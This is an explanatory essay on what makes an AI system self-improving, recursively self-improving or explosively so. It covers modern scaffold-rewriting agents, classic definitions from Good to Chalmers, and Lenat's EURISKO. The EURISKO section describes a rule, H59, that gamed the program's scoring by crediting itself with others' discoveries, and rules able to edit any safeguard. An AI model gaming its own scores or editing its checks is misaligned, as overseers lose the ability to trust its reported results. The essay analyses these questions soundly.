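# Criteria for calling an AI system recursively self-improving

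## What self-improving, recursively self-improving and explosively self-improving mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. The idea dates from the 1960s and was mostly theoretical for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have built dozens of programs that rewrite their own code, prompts or training data, and many of them describe their work as recursive self-improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 173 papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September 2026.

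"Self-improving" can describe a coding assistant that makes a modest improvement by saving a useful note for its next job. It would also describe a machine that designed better successors at an ever faster rate. Because these cases are so different, it helps to distinguish between self-improving, recursively self-improving and explosively self-improving systems.

### One agent and its parts

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI. AIDE² rewrites the code of a research agent, a program that takes a piece of code and a score and tries to raise the score. Over eight days it produced 99 rewrites and kept seven of them. The agent's grade on a set of AI research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Which of the three labels fits such a system depends on how its parts relate to each other, so the parts need names.

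The base model is the trained language model inside an agent. The scaffold, which some papers call the "harness", is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model work through a long task instead of only answering one prompt at a time. The research agent in AIDE² uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its base model. AIDE² edits only the scaffold and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers call such a base model frozen. The rewrites AIDE² kept include a new policy for choosing which earlier attempt to build on and a way of compressing the agent's notes as they accumulate.

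The improver is the part that proposes and makes the changes; some papers call it the "meta agent". In AIDE² it is a separate agent, AIDE-human, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years and which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It reads the earlier versions with their grades and writes a new one. The evaluator then decides whether the new version is better. It gives the new version a fixed sum of money to spend on each task, scores the results on data withheld from it, and averages the scores into a grade. If that grade beats the best so far, the improver edits the new version next. A cycle is one round of proposing a version, evaluating it, and keeping or rejecting it.

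Srikanth and colleagues call this loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But AIDE-human, not the rewritten agent, does the editing in every round. This usage is common. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, notes that people who build software agents now apply the term to loops that improve an external artifact around a frozen model. The argument over definitions is mostly about whether such loops should be called recursive.

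### Six conditions

People who try to draw the lines have proposed a number of requirements. Six of them do most of the work.

- *Persistence*: the change outlasts the task on which the system made it. A chatbot that corrects a wrong answer and then forgets the correction fails this; an agent that saves new code passes.
- *Self-application*: the changed system itself carries out the next cycle.
- *Improver gain*: the changed system is measurably better at making further improvements, and not only at its tasks.
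- *Generality*: the gains hold on tasks and domains that played no part in selecting them. The usual check is a held-out test, an evaluation on tasks that the system never saw and that never influenced which version it kept.
- *Autonomy from human selection*: people do not choose which changes survive.
- *Sustained returns*: the gain per cycle, for equal effort, holds steady or rises.

A system can be called simply "self-improving" if its own activity changes it in a lasting way and the change is an improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the term roughly as a process in which running the agent produces a signal that leads to a durable change in the model or the scaffold. A growing chat history does not count, because the agent discards it when the task ends.

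Whether a system improves itself depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is AIDE-human together with the agent it edits, then AIDE² changes a part of itself. If the system is AIDE-human alone, it changes a different system. Among the 90 studies whose authors call their own systems recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues counted 52 in which the changed piece belonged to the system running the loop, 25 in which the system went on to use the changed component, and 13 that improved a separate target. No fact about the software settles where the boundary goes, but readers can ask an author to choose one and use it consistently.

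Recursion requires both self-application and improver gain. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires only self-application. It calls a system recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system for later tasks and modifications. This seems too weak, because an agent could qualify even if it replaced its improver every cycle with one that was no better, or slightly worse. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter test. A successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

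Improver gain alone isn't enough for recursion either. If engineers find that version 40 of an agent is an excellent improver but keep using the old improver, the process isn't recursive. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, apply similar reasoning to A Self-Improving Coding Agent, a system that revises its own orchestration code and then scores better on benchmarks. They write that the scores don't settle whether the system is recursively self-improving, because that depends on how the revisions affect the procedure that makes later updates.

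A recursively self-improving process is explosive only if its returns rise. If each cycle makes the next improvement easier or larger, progress speeds up even without additional input. Steady returns would keep the process going without that acceleration, and shrinking returns would eventually stall it. The exact threshold depends mathematically on how fast improvements get harder to find. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, since computing power, energy, data and the time that experiments take can all limit it.

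The words "for equal effort" matter because AI development can accelerate when more work goes into it, even if each comparable improvement takes more work than the last. A chart of progress by date would then look explosive even though returns per unit of work were falling. As an example of expanding resources, Sunehag cites GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. It reported 7.38 billion code contributions in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier.

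### The disputed conditions

Press definitions of recursive self-improvement tend to require autonomy. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Sienicki and Sienicki argue instead that a research operation made up of people, AI agents and automated tests can improve recursively, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. They use "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case.

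There is a practical reason to keep autonomy separate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts systems by who validates each improvement. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, the feedback is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a fully closed loop, no human reviews the changes or the outcomes. Nearly all the surveyed systems are in the second group, so a definition that required a closed loop would exclude almost the whole field, regardless of whether the improvers were getting better.

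What people choose also matters. Weco's staff had a good deal of influence over AIDE² because they picked its tasks and wrote its scoring rule, but they did not pick the seven surviving rewrites. AIDE² therefore meets the condition stated above, but it would fail a stricter one that also forbade people to design the evaluator.

It is less clear which of these terms should require generality. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ties the prospect of an "explosive" transition to systems that can improve themselves with full autonomy over an extended range of capabilities. This makes breadth a requirement for explosive self-improvement but not for recursive self-improvement, which seems about right. A program could get steadily better at speeding up programs of its own type, including itself, and be useless for anything else. It would be recursive in a narrow domain, though few people would worry about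 it. Leaving the domain out of the description makes a system sound more general than it is. Chen and colleagues found that 30% of the 90 studies presented a broader scope in the title, abstract or introduction than the experiments covered. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and the figure was 55% in the random sample that people also coded, so 30% is probably too low.

### Two curves that look alike

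Improver gain distinguishes recursive improvement from ordinary repeated improvement. The usual evidence, a score that rises from cycle to cycle, does not show whether improver gain has occurred.

Two agents each start with a score of 20 out of 100. In every cycle, an improver makes twelve attempts to fix each agent's code. Some attempts work and the others do nothing, so an agent's gain is the number of working fixes times the points per fix. The first agent keeps the same improver throughout, while the second gets a new version each cycle that the previous version helped write.

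| Cycle | Fixed improver: fixes × points | Score | Replaced improver: fixes × points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 4 × 3 | 32 | 2 × 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 44 | 3 × 4 | 44 |
| 3 | 4 × 3 | 56 | 4 × 3 | 56 |
| 4 | 4 × 3 | 68 | 6 × 2 | 68 |
| 5 | 4 × 3 | 80 | 12 × 1 | 80 |

The score columns are identical, but the second agent's improver became six times as successful, going from two working fixes in twelve attempts to twelve in twelve. The scores don't show this improvement because the big, easy flaws were fixed first and the remaining ones were worth less and less. The fixed improver did not get better, but its scores kept pace because the flaws it worked through were equally valuable.

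An accelerating curve doesn't show that the improver is getting better either. If the fixed improver works on a program in which early repairs open the way to more valuable ones, its four fixes per cycle might be worth one point each in the first cycle, then two, three, four and five points each in the next four. The score would run 20, 24, 32, 44, 60, 80, accelerating even though the improver never changed.

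Chen and colleagues give a general version of this argument. If *g*(*s*, *I*) is the expected gain when improver *I* works on program *s* with a given budget, then there is an improver gain at *s* when *g*(*s*, later improver) is greater than *g*(*s*, earlier improver). An ordinary run never observes both quantities, because it pairs the first improver with the first program, the second improver with the second program, and so on. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the program determines which improver works on it, then data from any number of such runs are equally consistent with the choice of improver making no difference.

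A swap test does help, because it breaks up the pairs. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and the same budget, then compare what each one produces. In the invented example, the fixed improver would gain 12 points on its original program whether it came from the first cycle or the fifth. The other agent's first improver would gain 12 points on the original program, where a fix is worth six points, and its last would gain 72 if its skill carried over.

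That "if" is a limitation because a revised improver may work only with the learner it developed alongside, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out. Such an improver could fail on the old program and still work well in its own lineage. Testing from several starting points, specified in advance, reduces the problem but does not quite remove it.

MetaRSI is a system that updates its own improver. To test whether an update made the improver better, its developers ran the original and updated improvers on separate copies of the same released system, with the same budget. Chen and colleagues report that the original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. This is decent evidence that one update made the improver better, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would grow with further updates, as an explosive claim would require. Such tests are rare. Of 26 studies that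 claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 match both the starting point and the budget. Another 7 compare a whole run with a changing improver to a whole run with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile overall, but the two improvers are soon working on different programs.

The gains in the invented example are real by assumption, but in practice a score can rise without any improvement, because a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will sometimes keep a lucky one. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the original, and the scoring errors are independent, the loop will still accept about four of them on average. AIDE² accepted seven out of 99, which on its own is only weak evidence of real improvement. The better evidence is that Srikanth and colleagues also tested two of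 the accepted versions on four held-out benchmarks, and both beat the starting agent on all four. Luck in the selection scores would not carry over to tasks that weren't used for selection. AIDE² therefore has a good claim to be self-improving, but its main run cannot show that it is recursively self-improving, because the improver never changed.

### The label as a threshold

Which of these labels a system gets has only recently begun to matter much. Scribner reported in September 2026 that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw the training of new models as nearing the threshold of recursive self-improvement, with AI leading about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. Scribner also cited findings that AI feedback loops had not yet reached that threshold. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) described a planned bill from US Representative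 Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The Office of Rep. Whitesides has published a milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which the US standards agency NIST would track the capability.

How many systems a law of this kind covered would depend heavily on which condition it used. A ban on every system that meets the persistence condition would cover an agent that keeps notes between jobs. A ban that applied only after someone had demonstrated an improver gain would cover very few systems, and a developer could avoid it by never running the test.

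## Definitions from Good to Chalmers

Between 1965 and 2010, a statistician, a computer scientist, an AI theorist and a philosopher each tried to say what it would take for a machine to improve itself or build a better one. Their definitions differ, so a system that qualifies under one can fail another.

### The ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

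Good requires a machine that designs machines, but it need not edit its own code. The designer could stay unchanged while its successor took over the work. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interprets him the same way, with one system creating a second, which creates a third. AIDE²'s improver edits a different program, which Good's standard allows. AIDE² still falls short of that standard because the edited program never becomes the improver, and because neither program outdoes people at everything.

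Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the new machine should be better than the one that designed it, and not just better than human designs. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. Its best design will be better than the best design people could produce. The machine is itself a human design, so it can be no better than people's best, and its own best design must therefore be better than the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

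This gives an endless series of improvements but doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the improvements could shrink. Good doesn't discuss their size. If the first machine produced a successor 10% better, and each later gain were half the one before, no machine in the series would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

Good's 1965 definition, the one people remember, requires generality from the start, which is more than his argument needs. A machine that excelled at designing machines and was mediocre at everything else could start the same series. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good had asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one. As Chalmers notes, Good accompanied the 1965 definition with a prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000.

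### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is usually the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life. The searcher keeps generating pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the software and a proof about that program. It stops when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

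*utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the old software and searching on*

The machine then runs the new program, which can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side, the value of continuing to search, includes the value of every better rewrite that the old searcher might find later. The proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal for this reason, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The comparison also covers all later self-modifications, so it counts the loss if a rewrite raises rewards now but cripples the machine's ability to improve later.

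The machine does not need to calculate either side. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If the rewrite is quick to install and the machine will run for a long time afterward, it may be easy to prove that switching is better without knowing how much better.

None of this requires the machine to become a better improver. Schmidhuber describes an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete its proof searcher and do nothing but repeat the action from then on. His later survey, *2006* (2007), includes among the optimal changes "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". After such a rewrite, the machine would never improve again, even though the rewrite was optimal. Full access to one's own code is therefore a different property from improver gain, although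 people often treat the Gödel machine as the purest example of recursive self-improvement.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does anything impressive, mainly because the proofs are so hard to find. Part of the difficulty is that, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some changes that would help. Rice's theorem, a related result, rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber answers that people face the same limits, and that a machine with a finite life deals with a finite number of events, to which Rice's theorem hardly applies. This seems right, but it only shows that useful proofs may exist, and the machine still has to find them.

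The search takes a lot of computing time. The initial searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language had ten instructions, a program of thirty instructions would get roughly one part in 10³⁰ of the total. A proof that this program could write in one second would then take the searcher about 10³⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber's theorem about the searcher's efficiency leaves out constant factors like this one. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to shrink the factor, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

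The missing axioms are probably the biggest obstacle for today's agents. Whether a new prompt makes a language model better at programming depends on how billions of learned weights respond to future tasks. The machine can reason about those tasks with probabilities, but it still needs premises that imply a higher expected reward, and nobody knows how to write them down.

Testing replaced proof, although it was the older method. Schmidhuber and his collaborators had earlier used a "success-story algorithm", which periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward over the learner's life so far. The agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, including two named after Gödel, score new versions on benchmarks. Schmidhuber wanted more than testing because a machine with a single life cannot try one policy for its whole life and then go back and try another. Benchmark testing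 avoids this problem by using many copies on tasks that can be restarted, but the scores reflect only those tasks, whereas the target theorem covers a rewrite's effect on every later rewrite.

### Changing the part that does the improving

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about "seed AI", a program meant to gain intelligence mainly by improving itself. He developed the idea more fully in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

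Yudkowsky distinguishes several things that people might call self-improvement. A person can get better at a task, such as chess. People can also get better at improving, as they did when they discovered science and professional specialization, which sped up later discoveries. But their brains stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. Yudkowsky reserves the term recursive self-improvement for "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", which would be like people using science to redesign their own brains.

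Ordinary optimization doesn't count, on this view, because the optimizer stays fixed while its products improve. Natural selection made better and better brains, but those brains did not improve natural selection itself. Yudkowsky compares the difference to two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects $10 after one year, $20 in total after two and $30 after three, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. The rate of growth changes from a constant, *dy/dt* = *m*, to one that depends on what has accumulated so far, *dy/dt* = *my*. He doesn't think equations this simple can describe a real self-improving AI, but he argues that trends from before a feedback loop exists are a poor guide to what happens once it does.

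A loop of this kind can still yield little or no further improvement. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a form that runs faster. If it compiles itself, it will run faster, but it will usually apply the same optimizations as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Suppose instead that the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried all its optimizations. A version that is 20% faster would try 20% more of them. If the gains are proportional, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25%.

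This compiler applies its changes to itself, and each version is slightly better at improving the next. It meets the conditions of self-application and improver gain but still stalls almost at once, because each extra gain is a fifth of the one before. Another of the 2008 essays, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, compares this kind of process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got a self-sustaining reaction with *k* at 1.0006, and at 0.9994 it would have died away. The compiler's *k* is 0.2, since each gain produces another a fifth its size. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

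Yudkowsky expected that a real self-improving AI would either flatline or explode, and that steady growth in between would need a precisely tuned law of diminishing returns. He discussed those returns again in a longer paper in 2013. In his usage, a process can be recursive and still fizzle. It's less clear whether he would call a loop recursive if it produced no improver gain at all. He describes a compiler that speeds itself up once and then stops as "recursified", which suggests that the loop's structure is enough. But elsewhere he dismisses the same compiler because its improvements don't help it improve.

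Hanson objected to reserving the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture, because many earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to innovate. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson saw little sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. He thought tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

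Yudkowsky replied that a computer helps with only part of the work, giving perhaps a 10% advantage, and that a mouse "isn't recursive enough" because it does not design better mice. This is a reasonable account of why Engelbart's project did not take off, but it supports much of Hanson's point. If recursiveness is a matter of degree, Engelbart's team was on the same scale as a self-rewriting AI, and the disagreement is about how far along that scale an explosion begins.

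Yudkowsky's definition does not clearly settle whether agents with frozen base models qualify. If the base model is like the brain and the scaffold is like a set of good research habits, then a system that edits only its scaffold resembles human science, which he does not count as recursive self-improvement. But a rule for choosing which earlier attempt to build on is arguably a cognitive algorithm, and AIDE² rewrote such a rule. Yudkowsky had no reason to settle the question in 2008, when nobody was building agents from a large trained network and editable code around it.

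Later usage is much looser. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even when people still do almost all the work, and even when the gains quickly run out. By that standard, Engelbart's project would qualify if it used some AI.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers, a philosopher, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises run as follows:

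1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI will soon lead to AI+.
3. AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Every premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously an extendible method. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond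 a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible methods.

The second premise involves no recursion, because people could get from AI to AI+ by extending the method themselves, for example by training a larger network for longer. So Chalmers would expect a run of steadily better models, however fast, before recursion begins.

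Recursion comes in with the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let *G*(*x*) measure some ability of system *x*, such as programming, and let *G′*(*x*) be the highest value of *G* in any system that *x* could create. The ability is self-amplifying if two things hold:

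- People can create a system with more of the ability than they have, so *G′*(people) > *G*(people).
- Whenever a later system *a* has more of the ability than *b*, then *G′*(*a*)/*G′*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

If people can build a system 10% better than themselves, that system can build one at least 10% better again. After *n* generations the ability has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations of some kind of system, provided people can build the first one. Chalmers allows that a system much less intelligent than a human could also start the process if it could produce significantly better successors, although he wasn't sure that any such system exists.

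The thesis combines improver gain with something close to sustained returns, but it leaves out effort, because *G′* measures the best system that a designer could create, however much work that takes. A series in which each generation took ten times as much work as the last would satisfy the thesis, but would soon become impractically slow. Chalmers addresses speed separately by assuming that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

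### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and he illustrates it with the halving series. He replies that a small difference in design ability can make a huge difference to the result. His example is Turing, who helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of the kind. One exceptional person is weak evidence for a claim about every generation of machines. Chalmers also thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if intelligence had an upper limit close to the human level. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, later examined the limits that computation puts on such software.

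Chalmers's argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. He concedes that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. Growth of 10% per generation on the first scale is growth by a fixed number of points on the logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but this doesn't narrow the choice much when people's intuitions about machines differ. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, so it doesn't provide the scale that the proportionality thesis needs.

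Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* uses evidence about hardware to argue against the thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

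This is good evidence against an explosion that runs on faster chips alone. It is weaker evidence against Chalmers's thesis, which concerns improvements in the designer rather than the hardware. It also depends on how improvement is measured. On the usual chess rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The same machines can therefore appear to improve slowly or explosively, depending on which number is plotted.

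Most of the early critics did not address the thesis. Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* and expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on it.

Even if some ability does explode, it may not matter much. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Programming skill, for example, might repeatedly improve itself without improving scientific or social skill. This is another form of the generality condition, and he treats it as an open question, separate from whether the self-improvement loop works.

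Chalmers thinks that defeaters, especially motivational ones, are the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. People might decide not to build AI+, or might forbid it, as Khanna's planned bill would attempt to do. AI+ systems might themselves see no advantage in creating successors. Defeaters don't refute the argument, because they concern whether anyone uses the capacity, not whether it exists. Chalmers counts shortages of energy or money as defeaters, but he admits that a system without enough resources could equally be said to lack the capacity.

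The table shows how each of the four authors treats the six conditions. "Requires" means that the definition or argument fails without the condition. "Leaves open" means that the text is relevant to the condition but is consistent with either answer. "Ignores" means that the text doesn't cover it.

| Condition | Good | Schmidhuber | Yudkowsky | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires |
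| Self-application | Requires: machines design their successors | Requires, for as long as the proof search continues | Requires | Requires: each system creates the next |
| Improver gain | Requires, as part of being more intelligent | Leaves open: a rewrite may delete the improver | Requires for an explosion; unclear for recursion | Requires |
| Generality | Requires: all intellectual activities | Leaves open: any formal goal will do | Ignores in the definition | Leaves open, as a question of correlation |
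| Autonomy from human selection | Ignores | Requires: a proof decides | Leaves open: people may push the AI along early on | Leaves open: a human veto is a defeater |
| Sustained returns | Requires for an explosion, without argument | Ignores | Requires for an explosion, not for recursion | Requires per generation, not for equal effort |

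## EURISKO and the question of human selection

Two decades before Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat had a working program, EURISKO, whose rules could rewrite themselves and each other. EURISKO tried out its changes instead of proving that they were useful. Lenat went through the results each morning and threw some away, which makes the program an early test case for how much people can do before a system stops counting as self-improving.

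EURISKO grew out of AM, or Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM had moved on to arithmetic, but its heuristics were suited to sets and it could not change them. Lenat added a few by hand, which helped only slightly, so he built EURISKO to find new heuristics itself.

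### Rules that change rules

EURISKO stored each concept as a unit, a record with labelled slots, as Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983). The unit for a weapon in a war game had slots for its range, category and worth. Worth was a score from 0 to 1,000 that changed with experience. The worth of energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armor to withstand them.

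EURISKO stored heuristics as units, just as it did concepts. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a slower test of whether it did, and others held actions, such as defining a new concept. Because heuristics and concepts had the same format, a heuristic for improving concepts could also work on heuristics.

For example, a rule called H12 had succeeded many times, and EURISKO had another rule for generalizing anything with such a record. A third rule generalized H12 by changing AND to OR between the conditions in its quick test. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. It applied each new rule only some of the time while it tracked the results. Two became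 permanent, one in a modified form.

This changed how EURISKO modified its rules, which is the kind of change that improver gain requires. But Lenat gives no figures on whether later rule changes succeeded more often. He also stored the program's main control loop as units so that EURISKO could modify it, but every attempt produced bugs. That part of the improver stayed as people had written it. Many modern agents also keep part of their loop fixed.

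One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he couldn't see why it was rated so highly. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another rule was to delete all machine-written rules on the grounds that they were terrible, but EURISKO happened to delete that rule among the first.

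H59 was close to the best improvement EURISKO could make, as measured by the program's own scores. A rising score is poor evidence of improvement when the system can edit the score.

### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat's best-known result came from Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet and fight with it. He entered 146 units describing the game and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later alterations. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

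The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. At the national tournament in July 1981, a typical opponent had about 20 large ships. After four exchanges of fire, the opponent would have one ship left and EURISKO would have 46. Most opponents gave up sooner, and EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

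The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week beforehand, which was less time than the program had needed to find a good fleet the first time. But a design rule it had already learned still applied, which was that the best choice in fleet design was nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. This rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defense, which had a key role in the new fleet. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won a third time, so Lenat withdrew.

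The second win is probably the best evidence that EURISKO became a better improver, because heuristics from the first search seem to have shortened the second. The evidence isn't strong, because Lenat also had another year's experience, and nobody gave a fresh copy of EURISKO the 1982 game rules and the same amount of computing time. Even if the advantage was real, it was in designing fleets for one game.

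It is also hard to say how much the program contributed to either win. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat removed rules he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The Traveller work took about 1,300 hours, which implies roughly a hundred such reviews. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

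Lenat didn't measure this split. He says that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, but that he occasionally caught faulty design rules that the program would otherwise have spent a very long time correcting. If so, EURISKO might have reached a similar fleet without him, though perhaps not by July. He might also have slowed it down in places, since rewarding the rules he understood could displace good ones that he didn't. A second run without the morning reviews would have helped to show how much they affected the result.

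### Why progress levelled off

EURISKO's results outside the game were mixed. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, including 11 useful heuristics. None of these heuristics was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. By 1989, Lenat was asking why programs like EURISKO did not keep going until they became generally intelligent.

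Lenat had earlier blamed the way programs represent what they know. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that representation has a crucial role in discovery, and that learning new heuristics was much harder than it had first seemed. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp, a language close enough to mathematics that a small edit to a program often gives another sensible concept. Early versions of EURISKO stored heuristics as long pieces of Lisp, and the same kinds of edits nearly always ruined them. Lenat solved this by spreading each heuristic over many small slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and a high percentage of the edits then worked.

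But Lenat found that, to keep this solution working, EURISKO needed an average of one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it discovered. The program invented some of these slots, and people invented others. Without good new slots, the pieces of code would grow again and the edits would start to fail, much as they had in AM.

Haase (1987) partly rebuilt both programs and offers a different diagnosis in *Discovery Systems*, arguing that discovery stops when a program's new concepts can't serve as inputs to the next round. AM got from sets to numbers with a rule that turned any list into a list of identical tokens of the same length. The rule could do nothing further with its own output, and AM used it only once. Lenat himself saw that the lists represented numbers and named them "Numbers". This human help is easy to miss because it leaves no trace in the code that makes the discoveries.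 However, Haase's main example comes from AM, so it is less clear that EURISKO stalled for the same reason.

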